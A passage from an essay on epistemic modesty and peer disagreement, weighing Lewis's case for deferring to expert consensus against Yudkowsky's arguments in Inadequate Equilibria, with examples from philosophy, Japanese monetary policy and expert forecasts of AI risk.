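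Real people do not meet Aumann's conditions exactly. *Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004) reviews how far theorists could weaken them. If two people are nearly certain that they heard each other correctly and that both are sincere, their credences can differ only slightly. They also need not know every logical truth or be free of bias, so long as each has a "rational core" that corrects for errors in the rest of the mind, as a sensible chief executive corrects for subordinates' slanted reports.

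Cowen and Hanson also describe a sign that someone is failing to use another person's opinion. John thinks a car is six years old, and Mary says it is three. If John properly considers her estimate, Mary should be unable to predict whether his next estimate will be above or below three. In real arguments she usually can, because he will probably still say something higher.

If people don't share a common prior, however, they can disagree forever without making any error in reasoning. Cowen and Hanson suspect that people do have different priors, and that each person starts out believing that they reason better than others. In one survey they cite, 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. People readily criticise such self-flattery in others. Cowen and Hanson therefore tentatively conclude that most disagreements are dishonest. They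 mean that people break a standard they apply to everyone else, usually without noticing, not that they lie about what they believe.

This work makes it harder to be comfortable with a lasting disagreement, but it supports modest epistemology less than it may seem to. It doesn't show which of the two people is wrong, and two people can agree on something false. Aumann thought his theorem might count as evidence against common priors, since people who respect each other's opinions do go on disagreeing. He also thought they might disagree because each suspects the other of systematic bias.

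### Are the others really peers?

Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the equal weight view, which is that you should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as your own. By a peer on a question, he means someone you think would be as likely as you to be mistaken if the two of you disagreed about it. People who seem well matched in intelligence and learning may not count each other as peers in this sense.

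McGlynn (2007) recounts Elga's example of Ann and Beth, who come from opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about whether abortion is morally permissible. Ann admires Beth's intelligence and education but thinks she is wrong about many related moral questions. So even if Ann sets aside their arguments about abortion itself, she expects Beth to be the mistaken one, and the equal weight view doesn't require her to give Beth's opinion the same weight as her own.

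Someone who expects AI to escape human control within a few years and someone who finds the idea far-fetched will probably also disagree about how fast AI is improving, whether training can produce the goals developers intend, and how carefully companies will behave. So each can regard the other as unreliable on the whole subject.

But Ann uses her own answers to the related questions to judge Beth less reliable, and Beth can do the same to Ann. If some of those answers are equally open to dispute, the same problem arises for them. Elga's point shows that the equal weight view need not force everyone to suspend judgement about everything, but it doesn't show that Ann is right to be confident.

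Discounting people who hold mistaken views on related questions also offers less protection in a field where opinions don't form camps. Christensen (2026), in *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, cites David Bourget's analysis of a 2020 survey of philosophers. Bourget found no large schools of thought, and two philosophers picked at random are likely to disagree on roughly half of the survey's 100 questions. A philosopher who discounted everyone with mistaken views on related questions would have to discount nearly the whole profession. They could be right only if they were extremely lucky or exceptionally talented, and Christensen thinks it would be irrational to feel confident of being either. AI safety does have recognisable camps, so a member can more plausibly think that one camp has got most things right, but they would still need some reason to think it is their own.

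Lewis asks people who distrust experts, "How are you better?" Showing that ideology distorts economics, for example, doesn't answer the question, because ideology distorts amateurs' views too, and economists still know more. Yudkowsky replies that a careful outsider can sometimes tell in advance where the experts will fail.

### Can one's own reasoning break the tie?

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines five friends sharing a restaurant bill. One does the sum in their head and becomes highly confident that each person owes $43. Another does the same and gets $45. The two have equally good records at this, and neither is tired or has drunk more than the other. Christensen thinks the first friend should now be about equally confident in the two answers.

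The loss of confidence can be large. If each friend makes a mistake in one sum out of a hundred, the first could reasonably be 99% sure of $43 before hearing the other's answer. Afterwards, the first friend should be just under 50% sure, because each is equally likely to have made a mistake and there is a tiny chance that both did.

The first friend may object that they can follow their own working but have only the other's word for $45. Christensen replies that, before dinner, the first friend would not have expected either of them in particular to be wrong if they disagreed. The first friend also knew then that in any disagreement they would find their own working convincing, so having convincing working now gives them no new reason to favour their answer.

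Elga has another argument for the same conclusion. Two friends watch a long series of close horse races and never find out the official results. Suppose one of them is 70% confident of being right whenever they disagree. After a hundred disagreements, this friend would expect to have been right about seventy times, and would conclude that they were a much better judge than the other. But it is absurd to reach this conclusion just by noticing the disagreements.

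If the second friend instead says that each person owes $450, which is more than the whole bill, Christensen thinks the first friend can more or less ignore the answer. Checking a share against the total is far more reliable than mental arithmetic, and the second friend has evidently not done it.

Elga discusses a similar case, with answers of $28 and $280, and then supposes that each person finds the other's answer equally absurd and that each has had to concede about half of their past disputes of this kind. Each should then go back to thinking that either of them may be right. This matters for AI risk because some people find it absurd to fear a takeover and others find it absurd not to. The feeling that a view is absurd is good evidence against it only if such feelings have been reliable in the past.

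Kelly argues in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* that all this leaves out the original evidence. He accepts that people should suspend judgement when they disagree about a photo finish, or when two equally reliable thermometers read 68 and 72 degrees, but denies that one can generalise from these cases. On his Total Evidence View, what it is reasonable to believe after a disagreement depends on both the evidence the two people assessed and the fact that they disagree.

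Suppose the evidence on some question supports a credence of 0.2. One colleague correctly arrives at 0.2, while the other misreads the evidence and arrives at 0.8. If they split the difference, both end up at 0.5. They would also have ended up at 0.5 if the evidence had supported 0.8 and the first colleague had misread it. A rule that makes the original evidence irrelevant in this way seems a poor account of responding to evidence.

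Kelly also thinks that the same evidence may permit slightly different credences. If two people hold such credences and each recognises the other's as perfectly reasonable, he sees no reason for either to change. Christensen considers a case with higher stakes, in which two doctors have studied the same patient. One gives a 65% probability to the diagnosis that calls for an excruciating treatment, and the other gives it 35%. It would be odd for the first doctor to call the colleague's figure just as reasonable and then order the treatment without any change of mind.

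Kelly seems right that a disagreement doesn't cancel the evidence. But the colleague who misread the evidence can't tell this by introspection, and will feel just as entitled to keep their view as the one who read it correctly. Elga points out that comparing answers gives neither of them any evidence about who did better, even when one did much better. Kelly's view is therefore hard to follow as advice, though it gives people a reason to go back to the evidence. The diners can check their answers with a calculator, but people who disagree about AI in 2035 have no comparable check.

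### Does equal weight mean averaging?

Suppose two engineers each have a credence of 0.5 that a new AI model can do a certain task. They run separate tests, whose errors are independent, and each arrives at 0.8. Each test favours the claim by 4 to 1, so the two together favour it by 16 to 1. The engineers' joint credence should therefore be 16/17, or about 0.94, rather than the average of 0.8.

In general, if two people start from the same prior odds O₀ and reach odds O₁ and O₂ on independent evidence, their joint odds should be O₁ × O₂ / O₀. Suppose the engineers had both started at a credence of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) and their tests had lowered it to 0.8 (4 to 1). Their joint odds would then be 16 to 9, a credence of 0.64. Two reports of 0.8 can therefore justify a credence well above or well below 0.8, depending on the prior. If both engineers had only read the result of the same test,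 they should stay at 0.8.

Lewis acknowledges the problem in his notes and gives an extreme example that he credits to Hal Finney. Someone flips two coins out of sight and tells one person how the first landed and another how the second landed. Both coins land heads, so each person reports a credence of 1/2 that both are heads. Each then realises that the other would have reported 0 if their coin had landed tails, so both move to 1.

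Lewis expects that a more exact rule would give much the same results as splitting the difference. That is plausible when people have discussed all their evidence, as Adam and Beatrice have, but much less plausible when they have evidence of their own. For example, the average for the newcomer at 0.2 and the four colleagues at 0.8 was 0.68. If all five had started at 0.5 and used independent evidence, the right joint credence would be 64/65, or about 0.98. In practice they have mostly read the same papers, so the right figure is surely much lower.

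This is consistent with giving equally reliable people equal weight, since multiplying the odds also treats everyone alike. Elga says that the equal weight view does not in general call for simple averaging. But to follow other people well, a person needs to know their credences and also roughly what evidence they used and how much of it they shared.

### Ignoring arguments one cannot judge

A person can arrive at something like modesty by doubting their own judgement, even if they haven't shown that other people's is any better. Alexander (2019), in *[REPOST] Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay he first published in 2013, recalls reading the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky when he was young. The book seemed obviously correct, and so did the rebuttals, but then the replies to the rebuttals made him feel silly for having doubted Velikovsky. He stopped going back and forth after reading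 other cranks, whose theories were almost as convincing and contradicted one another. He decided that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history, and that he would believe the professors and ignore anyone who tried to persuade him otherwise.

The reasoning applies Bayes' rule. How much an argument should move someone depends on how much more likely they are to find it convincing if its conclusion is true than if it is false. Someone who would be convinced 90% of the time in either case learns nothing from being convinced. A better judge might be convinced by 90% of arguments for true conclusions and 30% of arguments for false ones. If this person gives a strange claim a credence of 0.01, a convincing argument should raise it to only about 0.03.

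Alexander says he still trusts his own reason in most cases, and ignores it mainly on notoriously deceptive subjects he knows little about. He thinks most people should be much more cautious than he is, because swindlers and politicians could otherwise talk them into anything.

Distrusting clever arguments can lead to different conclusions from Lewis's policy of deferring to experts. It keeps people close to what they believed before they heard the argument, which may not be what the experts believe. The conclusion that the AI safety community accepts seems strange to a newcomer, so a newcomer who distrusts clever arguments might ignore the whole field. One who follows Lewis would ask who the relevant experts are and what they think.

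The policy also rejects strange conclusions that are true, some of which may be urgent. Someone following it would have dismissed the early arguments about AI risk and changed their mind only after prestigious people did, when there might be little time left to prepare. Alexander accepts that the policy has a cost. He says people who never learn this helplessness are more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths, but are also the only ones who can discover that something basic is wrong.

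Lewis faces the same objection, since a modest person must often wait for a new idea to win over their peers. He mentions the horror of slavery as something that people needed to recognise quickly. He replies that although modesty does worse when a maverick is right, it does better in the more common case where the maverick is wrong. He is probably right about which case is more common, but ignoring one correct warning of a catastrophe could do more damage than wasting a great many hours on cranks.

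Lewis's notes include a suggestion he credits to Pablo Stafforini. Someone with an unorthodox argument and someone who doubts it can bet on whether a particular expert would find it persuasive. They pay the expert to read the argument, and the loser covers the fee. This is much faster than waiting for a whole field to accept the argument, and neither of them has to be able to judge it.

### Modesty about modesty

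Modest epistemology is itself disputed. The philosopher Weatherson notes that the equal weight view is one more philosophical position, and Lewis concedes that only a minority of epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and belief, hold views like his. It seems to follow that someone who accepts modest epistemology should give it up. Christensen, who defends a version of it, told the interview site 3:16 AM that he was less confident in it than he would be if all excellent epistemologists agreed, but probably a bit more confident than it allows.

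*Epistemic modesty*, a blog post published a few days after Lewis's essay, raises a related difficulty. A person who forms beliefs by some method should allow for the chance that the method is flawed, and so be a little less confident. But the adjusted method may also be flawed, which calls for another adjustment. Unless the adjustments shrink quickly, the person ends up believing hardly anything.

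One solution is to exempt modesty from its own rule. Elga (2010) argues in *How to disagree about how to disagree* that a rule of giving ground in disputes produces incoherent advice when the dispute is about that rule. He therefore recommends giving ground on many matters but not on how to handle disagreement. Lewis makes the same exception and admits that it is inelegant.

In his 2026 article in the *Canadian Journal of Philosophy*, Christensen rejects the exemption because philosophers are no more reliable about rationality than about anything else. He defends the principle that rational confidence should reflect evidence of one's own fallibility. Suppose people short of oxygen feel clear-headed but get only one calculation in six right. Someone who learns they are in this state should have a credence of about 1/6 in the answer they have just reached, however obvious it seems.

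Christensen then asks what happens when such a person defers to others about the principle itself. In the example, Modini, a philosophy student, accepts the principle until she meets more experienced students who hold that rational people trust their own judgement and ignore evidence that they may be mistaken. She defers to them and concludes that they are probably right. But she still discounts her own judgement, so she now forms beliefs in a way she considers irrational. Philosophers call this epistemic akrasia, and many think it can never be rational.

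Modini could reply that she would rather be accurate than rational. Christensen defended akrasia this way in earlier work, but he now thinks the defence doesn't always succeed, because a modest student may also defer to others about what accuracy is. Suppose they convince her that the inaccuracy of a credence is its distance from the truth, where true is 1 and false is 0. If her modest credence in some claim is 0.75, its expected inaccuracy is 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375. For a bolder credence of 0.95, it is 0.75 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.95 = 0.275. So by the measure she now accepts, she should expect her modest credence to be less accurate than the bolder one.

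Christensen answers that Modini doesn't need the defence. Someone who has watched a die land on two in a sixth of many throws is right to have a credence of 1/6 that the next throw will be a two, whatever they think about the nature of accuracy. Evidence about one's own mistakes works the same way. Learning that a belief is irrational usually gives a person reason to revise it, because irrationality usually comes from something that also makes error likely, such as tiredness or bias. Modini's belief counts as irrational only because she has taken her own fallibility into account, which is not a sign of error.

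If this is right, a thoroughly modest person can be coherent, and one of the best-known objections to modesty fails. But the principle Christensen defends is weaker than Lewis's thesis. He leaves open how far people should lower their confidence, and he does not hold that the balance of other people's credences should dominate. He still expects the principle to rule out high confidence in many controversial philosophical claims, and it would presumably do the same for many claims about the future of AI.

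Christensen adds that people can go on arguing for a theory without being confident that it is true. Lewis quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who works in much this way. Sumner thinks that economists like him should reach conclusions about macroeconomics independently of the consensus, but should carry out the consensus policy if someone made them dictator.

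## The argument for trusting one's own reasoning

Eliezer Yudkowsky also reads Sumner, but drew nearly the opposite lesson. In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), he describes becoming confident, from reading Sumner's blog and a few others, that the Bank of Japan was making a serious mistake, although he was no economist. He wrote the book partly to defend such confidence against what he calls modesty, the view that you can't expect to do better than other people because you might just be deluding yourself.

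His case rests on three premises:

1. How far to trust a consensus depends on whether the people behind it gain by being right.
2. This varies from field to field, and an outsider can often find out how things stand in a particular one.
3. Good reasoners use all the evidence they have, including evidence about other people's incentives.

If these premises are true, a general rule of modesty throws away usable information, and so does a general rule of defying experts. Lewis could accept the third premise and much of the first, since he gives extra weight to people who are better placed to judge. A commenter on Lewis's essay guessed that the two sides agree about ideal reasoning but disagree about how hard it is to notice when important institutions are failing. That seems right, so the main disagreement is over the second premise.

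### Market prices and three kinds of failure

Yudkowsky begins with a case in which he defers completely. He doesn't believe he can predict a 5% move in Microsoft's share price over the next two months. Investment firms hire physicists to study such prices, pay them by results, and soon learn whether they were right. Anyone who spots an error can make money from it, and their trades correct the price. In an old joke, an economist refuses to pick up a $20 bill because someone would have taken it already. That is silly on a quiet street, but a bill that has lain for hours on the floor of Grand Central Station is probably fake or glued down.

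House prices lack one of these safeguards, because nobody can bet against an individual house. If optimists bid up the prices in a town, people who foresee a fall can only stay away. Houses there may be plainly overpriced, but bargains will be scarce, because any investor can buy them. So a buyer can trust their own judgement that the town's houses cost too much, but should be suspicious if they think they have found a cheap one. Yudkowsky calls such a market inexploitable but not efficient. He calls a field adequate if it has already found the cheap improvements of some stated size, such as a way to save 10,000 lives for $100,000.

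He traces inadequacy to three sources and illustrates them with the intravenous feeding of babies who can't digest food. By his account, American hospitals kept using a soybean oil formula for years after small studies suggested that fish oil was much safer. In a trial he quotes, 18 of 49 babies given soybean oil died or needed a liver transplant, compared with 4 of 42 given fish oil.

One source of failure is that the people who make a decision may not benefit from making it well. Scientists who ran a large study to confirm an effect would get little credit, because recognition in journals and history books goes to whoever reported it first. Another is asymmetric information, where some people know things they can't credibly pass on. A doctor who warns about the formula competes with countless other people raising alarms, and the public can't tell which of them are right. The third is a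 bad equilibrium, a situation that many people would like to leave but nobody can leave on their own. Universities hire researchers who publish in prestigious journals, so researchers write what those journals accept, even if they would all prefer a system that rewarded replication.

Yudkowsky reasons the same way about AI. Before 2015, hardly any academics worked on alignment, which a modest person might have taken as a sign that there was nothing useful to do. He thought this was weak evidence, because academics need a steady supply of papers and alignment offered few. His own institute lived on donations and could ignore the journals. This explains how useful work could have gone undone, though it doesn't show that the institute's work was useful. The same reasoning also gives reason to doubt the AI safety community's own consensus, because its members depend on a few funders and may wait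 ten years to learn whether a forecast was right.

### The Bank of Japan

In a paper on AI and economic growth, Yudkowsky wrote that he wouldn't use Japan as his model of an advanced economy because its central bank was creating far too little money. A friend he calls John asked how he could know that. John said Japan's slow growth might be explained by its ageing population, the small number of women with jobs, or heavy regulation. He added that macroeconomists have little data and predict poorly, and that he had seen Yudkowsky take up contrarian views before and be badly wrong.

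Yudkowsky's answer begins with incentives. Only the Bank of Japan could change the country's money supply, and its governors would receive no bonus if the economy grew by a trillion dollars. Traders who saw the mistake could allow for it in share prices but couldn't correct it. He therefore wouldn't have been surprised to find the bank competent, or very surprised to find it incompetent. He sided with the bank's critics because he could more or less follow their arguments and their earlier predictions had done well. He compares taking a side in an existing dispute, rather than devising a monetary policy himself, to picking the likely winner among four runners in a fifty-kilometre race instead of running it.

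Less than a month after this exchange, the bank changed its policy. Under a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, and pressure from the prime minister, Shinzo Abe, it began buying huge quantities of bonds with newly created money. Yudkowsky reports that real output, which had been falling, then grew by 2.3%. He concluded that a shortage of money had been holding the economy far below its capacity, and that we shouldn't be surprised when an amateur can tell which economists are right about a central bank.

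Later evidence supports him only in part. Stanford APARC's *Stanford economist evaluates Japan’s monetary policy assessment* credits the policy with early success, as people came to expect inflation, real interest rates fell, and share prices and economic activity rose. But Shirai (2017), in *Super-easy monetary policy and reflating Japan’s economy*, noted that underlying inflation was still below the bank's 2% target after four years. Kowalewski (2023) found that inflation stayed well below the target for most of the decade and clearly exceeded it only from early 2022, for reasons the bank considered temporary and external. Kumakura, in *Japan's Monetary Policy Misadventure*, calls the programme misconceived because Japan's deflation had been small and was partly a statistical artefact.

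The LessWrong post *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* disputes the growth figures. Real output grew by only about 1% a year from 2013 to 2017, and output before adjusting for inflation by about 2%. Sumner replied that the growth of Japan's working-age population had slowed sharply, so the economy's normal growth rate was falling too. He added that unemployment had dropped below its level in the last boom and that share prices had moved as expected if the policy was working. He thought the critic had shown only that Yudkowsky might be wrong. Another reader defended Yudkowsky by arguing that the bank never carried out the policy he favoured, since inflation never rose and stayed up. If so, the weak growth doesn't refute his theory, but the 2.3% can't count as evidence for it either.

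It is also unclear how much damage the old policy did. One commenter on the book pointed out that output per working-age adult grew by 1.4% a year in Japan between 1992 and 2007, compared with 2.0% in the United States. Over fifteen years, that difference left Japan's output per working-age adult about 8% lower than it would have been at the American rate. This would be an enormous loss if the bank had caused all of it, but some of John's other explanations probably account for part of it, and the American figure ends at the peak of a financial bubble.

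Even if Yudkowsky was right about the bank, the example doesn't distinguish his method from Lewis's very well. Ben Bernanke and other eminent economists had criticised the bank's policy, so a modest person who looked into it would have found the experts divided and would not have trusted the bank either. Yudkowsky expects this reply and calls the example cherry-picked. The episode shows that an amateur can find a respectable side in an expert dispute, but it is weak evidence that amateurs can usually tell which side is right.

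### Finding failure wherever one looks

Yudkowsky concedes that a careless person will find inadequacy in any field they examine, whether or not it is there. His example is someone who blames the dangerous baby formula on parents not really loving their newborns. If that were true, parents would make little effort, but some drove for hours every month to buy the fish-oil version from a hospital in Boston. He also admits that he bet against the discovery of the Higgs boson because he had read attacks on theoretical physics, and that he lost.

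A comment under *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, the book's last chapter, raises a harder problem. Yudkowsky estimates how likely society is to have missed an idea if the idea is good, but someone deciding whether to try the idea needs to know how likely it is to be good, given that it looks good and society hasn't adopted it.

Even if a field misses most good ideas, an idea it hasn't adopted can still be unlikely to work. Suppose an amateur thinks of 1,000 promising treatments, of which 20 would work. If doctors have already adopted 18 of the 20 and none of the others, then 2 of the remaining 982 would work, or 0.2%. If the medical system is much worse and has adopted only 4 of the 20, then 16 of the remaining 996 would work, or 1.6%. Learning that the system is bad makes an unused idea about eight times as likely to work, but it still has more than a 98% chance of failing.

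Yudkowsky's wife had severe winter depression, and the usual treatment, an hour a day in front of a small light box, had not helped. He spent about $600 on 130 bright bulbs for their home, without worrying much about why doctors didn't already recommend this. Her symptoms mostly disappeared in the first winter and partly in the second, when she spent most of her time under fewer lights. If the chance of success were 1.6%, a $600 experiment would be worth the money only if success were worth more than about $37,000. But Yudkowsky had better odds, because a stay in sunny Chile had already relieved his wife's symptoms, which gave him reason to think more light would help. His knowledge of this one patient was probably more useful to him than his theory of medical research.

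He also sets limits on how often people should expect to beat the experts. He thinks most people will substantially improve on their civilisation's knowledge at most twice in their lives, after years of work. About once a year, they might combine the ideas of existing dissenters into something that works better for them than the standard advice. They can take sides in expert disputes much more often.

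Lewis doubts that people can choose those sides well. He compares people admired as "correct contrarians" to venture capitalists, whose bold bets succeed more often than chance but still usually fail. Some of these contrarians will also have been lucky rather than skilled. He concludes that a successful contrarian's opinion should lower our confidence in the consensus but not make us adopt the contrarian's view. The contrarian should do the same, and treat their own hunch as a reason to investigate further.

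### Judging whom to trust

Yudkowsky argues that people who defer to others still have to use their own judgement to decide whose opinions count. He once asked a man who wanted to weigh everyone's opinion equally why he didn't believe in God, as most of humanity does. The man replied, "Just no." Yudkowsky asked why he couldn't then say "just no" to an interpretation of quantum mechanics. If someone can choose to defer only to scientists, who are mostly atheists, a believer can just as well choose to defer only to priests.

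This works well against the view that Yudkowsky attributes to Hal Finney, who proposed starting from the majority's opinion on most questions. Lewis's doctrine is less crude. He gives God's existence a credence of about 0.1. He mostly discounts the number of believers, because they didn't form their beliefs independently, and he also discounts the views of philosophers of religion, because believers are more likely to enter that field. His credence isn't much lower because some very clever and careful people are religious.

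Lewis is using his own judgement here, and he says that nobody can start without some. He also admits that choosing the experts can be nearly as hard as answering the question. In the early 1940s, specialists in explosives would have said that a bomb thousands of times more powerful was impossible, while the physicists working on one would have said it was possible. A modest observer had to decide whether the question was really about explosives or about physics. Lewis worries that such choices let people arrive at whatever answer they already favoured.

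Yudkowsky has shown that modesty depends on judgement, but judging experts may still be easier than judging their subject. A patient can choose a good surgeon without being able to operate. Yudkowsky's own comparison with picking a runner supports the same point, and someone who accepts that point has some reason to defer.

He does defer to particular people when experience gives him a reason. He and his colleague Anna Salamon once disagreed about how to teach people to abandon failing projects. She wanted to improvise a session with volunteers, while he wanted to write a careful script first. He and others spent about two months on the script, and it failed when someone tried it. Salamon had heard all his reasons, still disagreed, and was right. He now hesitates to disagree with her once she has heard him out. A rule of trusting the person with the better public record would have favoured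 him at the time.

### Dreamers and cranks

Modest people often reply that a crank could say all of this too. Yudkowsky thinks this reply proves too much, because the same reasoning would undermine your confidence that you are awake. Suppose a third of the moments at which people believe they are awake occur in dreams. If you may consider only your belief that you are awake, you should give yourself a 67% chance of being right. But you can also look away from a page of print and back. Suppose the print stays the same 95% of the time if you are awake, and only 10% of the time if you are dreaming. If you try this and the print stays the same, your odds of being awake rise from 2:1 to 19:1, or 95%. Dreamers may never think of trying this, but that doesn't weaken your evidence.

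The argument is sound, but anyone who relies on it needs evidence that a deluded person would be less likely to have. Feeling clear-headed isn't such evidence, because the oxygen-deprived people Christensen describes felt clear-headed too. Yudkowsky cites his study of cognitive biases and his practice at correcting them as reasons to expect better judgement than average. Those are good reasons if people who have done the same are right more often, but someone would have to check whether they are. Lewis could accept such a record as grounds for giving someone's opinion more weight.

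*Hero Licensing* (Yudkowsky, 2017) presents the dispute as an imaginary conversation set in 2010. A character called Pat Modesto learns that Yudkowsky is writing a Harry Potter story about rational thinking. A masked visitor from 2014 describes the story's future success, including that it becomes the most reviewed of more than 500,000 stories on its website, and asks how likely an outcome at least that good would have seemed. Yudkowsky's younger self says 10%. Pat considers 0.1% extremely generous and reminds him that being wrong feels just like being right. The younger Yudkowsky replies that people can say this to anyone, right or wrong, so it doesn't help tell the two apart.

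Pat's reminder can still help someone who has not considered how often similar projects fail. Only one story in 500,000 can rank first, so Pat's 0.1% already assumes that this author's chances are about 500 times better than average. If two real people had recorded these forecasts in 2010, the story's success would have favoured the bolder forecast by 100 to 1. But Yudkowsky wrote most of the dialogue in 2014, when he knew how the story had done, so it illustrates his argument but does not test it.

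In the book, the younger man is impatient with Pat and complains more broadly that people misuse the outside view by choosing whatever comparison predicts failure. The blog Bayesian Investor's *Book review* says he goes too far. It contrasts him with Philip Tetlock, whose research found that the best forecasters look for comparisons even when an event seems unique, and combine them with the details of the case.

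As for cranks, Yudkowsky answers that no advice is safe from people determined to misuse it, and he expects some readers to misuse his. But he has never heard of modesty rescuing an overconfident person, and he fears that the people who follow advice to be modest are mostly those who already doubt themselves too much. Lewis notes that most cranks have a story about why the experts can't see the truth, and that such stories have a poor record. Cranks don't know they are cranks, so a reader can't easily tell whether he is one. Yudkowsky's remedy is to bet on everything and change one's mind quickly after losing. That is good advice about next month's events, but it offers little protection to someone with an unusual theory about AI in 2040, because the bet would take years to settle.

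### Status and self-doubt

Yudkowsky also thinks modesty appeals to some people because of anxious underconfidence, an excessive fear of trying something and failing. One job-seeker who had programmed in every previous job considered studying for three months before applying anywhere, when a single interview would have shown whether this was necessary. Another cause Yudkowsky proposes is status regulation, the urge to put down people who claim a higher status than others think they have earned. He suspects this urge is at work because people often criticize ambitious plans as overconfident but rarely criticize timid ones as underconfident, although both errors are equally bad for accuracy.

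Yudkowsky uses this theory cautiously. He thinks people should show why an idea is wrong before speculating about why others believe it, so he puts this chapter after his other arguments. When he asks whether John sided with the Bank of Japan because it was powerful and prestigious, he says that writing the paragraph left a bad taste in his mouth. Modesty could be correct even if people adopt it for emotional reasons, and Yudkowsky could be right about Japan even if he were vain.

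One commenter thought that most people have the opposite problem and are overconfident. Investors and employers reward confidence, and the commenter suspected that evolution does too. If half of a group are 90% sure that a claim is true and the other half are 90% sure that it is false, only half of them can be right. Another commenter answered that Yudkowsky was describing effective altruists and rationalists he had met, not people in general. Yudkowsky estimates that roughly 90% of the advice on confidence he gives in person is to be bolder.

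Lewis knew the same communities and thought them arrogant. He complained of people who announced solutions to famous problems about free will or quantum mechanics without knowing the basics, but deferred far too much to a few admired insiders. Both men may be right, because Yudkowsky was mostly advising people on what to attempt, while Lewis was criticising what they claimed to know. The job-seeker with a 20% chance of getting a position can sensibly apply for it, which takes courage but no unusual beliefs.

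### When most experts reject modesty

Besides exempting modesty from its own rule, Lewis argues that its unpopularity among epistemologists counts against it less than it seems to. The critics may be defending a person's right to stand firm, without claiming that people who stand firm are more accurate. If so, there may be less disagreement among those who care only about accuracy. Lewis concedes that this argument is weakened because a modest person should also consult others about whether accuracy is all that matters.

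He adds that many theories run into trouble when people apply them to themselves. For example, someone who gives other people's disagreement only some weight might notice that most philosophers give it less, and so move towards the philosophers' rule. They must then consider the same disagreement again under the new rule, and may never settle on one. A person who ignores all disagreement avoids this problem, but would also have to ignore the evidence of a street full of neighbours' bins. Lewis also notes that the objection shows at most that people shouldn't believe in modesty, not that modesty is false.

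These answers make the objection less serious, but the exemption still helps Yudkowsky's case. If Lewis may trust his own reasoning against most experts on how to handle disagreement, he needs to explain why others may not do the same on other disputed questions. He can fairly answer that the rule needs this exemption to be coherent, and doesn't need one for ordinary questions about economics or AI. But that answer gives no independent evidence that the rule is right.

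Philosophers have also argued that modesty is incoherent in a narrower sense. David Lewis, who is not the Lewis of this debate, thought you can't fully trust a method that rates another method as better. Such a method would be like a consumer magazine that advised its readers to buy a rival. Daoust, in *Should Agents Be Immodest?*, replies that people who work in groups can reasonably use one method while rating another as better.

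He imagines a jury of 99 people who each reach the right verdict 90% of the time and judge independently, without discussing the case. The majority will be right more than 99.99% of the time. One juror, Nicolas, has voted but hasn't yet heard the result. He knows that the majority's judgement is better than his own. He also knows how every other juror reasons, so he could work out the verdict himself, but at five minutes for each juror that would take more than eight hours. If he and the others gave up their own ways of judging because the group's was better, there would be no group judgement left to rely on. So Nicolas should go on judging in his own way, even though he believes a better way is available, and accept the verdict when it comes.

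Daoust adds that this depends on being in a group. If Nicolas were alone on a desert island, he might have to choose between a quick method that is right 90% of the time and a week-long method that is right 99% of the time. Nobody would tell him the better answer if he waited, so he would have more reason to do the work himself.

His argument is about which standards of reasoning people may use, so it doesn't settle how far they should defer. It does show that people can both think for themselves and defer, provided they do so in the right order. A juror who guessed the majority's view and voted for it would add nothing to the verdict. AI researchers are in a harder position than jurors because they talk to one another constantly, don't know how reliable they are, and have no set date on which they will learn the answer.

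### Where Lewis and Yudkowsky part

Lewis and Yudkowsky both think an amateur who wants to bet that Google's shares will fall should trust the market over their own analysis, however persuasive they find it. Lewis imagines his mother planning such a bet, and would tell her that the professionals on the other side have more data, more computers and more experience. Yudkowsky would tell her that if her reasoning were correct, someone would already have made money from it and moved the price.

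Lewis and Yudkowsky would disagree about how an amateur should judge whether a central bank is keeping money too tight. Suppose that 60% of the relevant economists think it is, and that an intelligent amateur agrees with them after several months of reading both sides. Lewis would have the amateur stay at a credence of about 0.6, because one more amateur's opinion hardly changes the balance among people who have studied the subject for decades. Yudkowsky would tell the amateur to look at what the bank's governors stand to gain or lose, which economists have predicted recent events correctly, and whose arguments hold up. If all of this supported the view that money is too tight, the amateur might reasonably reach 0.9. Only the amateur who followed Yudkowsky would then accept a bet that risks $300 to win $100 if the bank's policy is too tight, because the bet is worth taking only above a credence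 of 0.75.

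## Choosing whose consensus to follow

An amateur who wants to follow the consensus on central banking at least knows roughly who the relevant economists are. On AI risk, several groups have some claim to be the experts, and their answers differ enormously. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the probabilities that well-known people give to an AI catastrophe. Among those close to AI safety, Christiano gives 46%, Karnofsky 50%, Hendrycks more than 80% and Yudkowsky more than 95%. The median machine-learning researcher in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gave 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. In a forecasting tournament in 2022, the median superforecaster gave AI-caused extinction by 2100 a probability of 0.38%. (Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting world events over short periods.)

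Some of these people count only extinction as a catastrophe, while others include a permanent loss of human control, but that can hardly explain a hundredfold difference in their estimates. The general public's estimate is harder to know, because pollsters often ask what people want rather than what they expect. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, which is compatible with almost any of these probabilities. So a newcomer who decides to defer to the experts still doesn't know whether to believe 0.4%, 5% or 50%.

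### Goldman's tests

The philosopher Alvin Goldman examined this difficulty in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). A novice hears two apparent experts contradict each other but knows too little to judge their claims. Elga's question of which expert is more likely to be wrong doesn't help the novice much, because answering it usually requires some views on related matters.

Goldman thought the novice could still learn something from the two experts' arguments, their credentials, how many other experts agree with each, what each stands to gain, and how often each has been right before. He put most hope in past records, because a novice who can't follow an astronomer's calculation of an eclipse can check whether the eclipse happens when predicted.

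Experts' arguments help even a novice who can't check the premises, because the novice may notice that one expert answers objections while the other only repeats a claim. Goldman knew that this was weak evidence, since a fluent speaker may just be better at debating.

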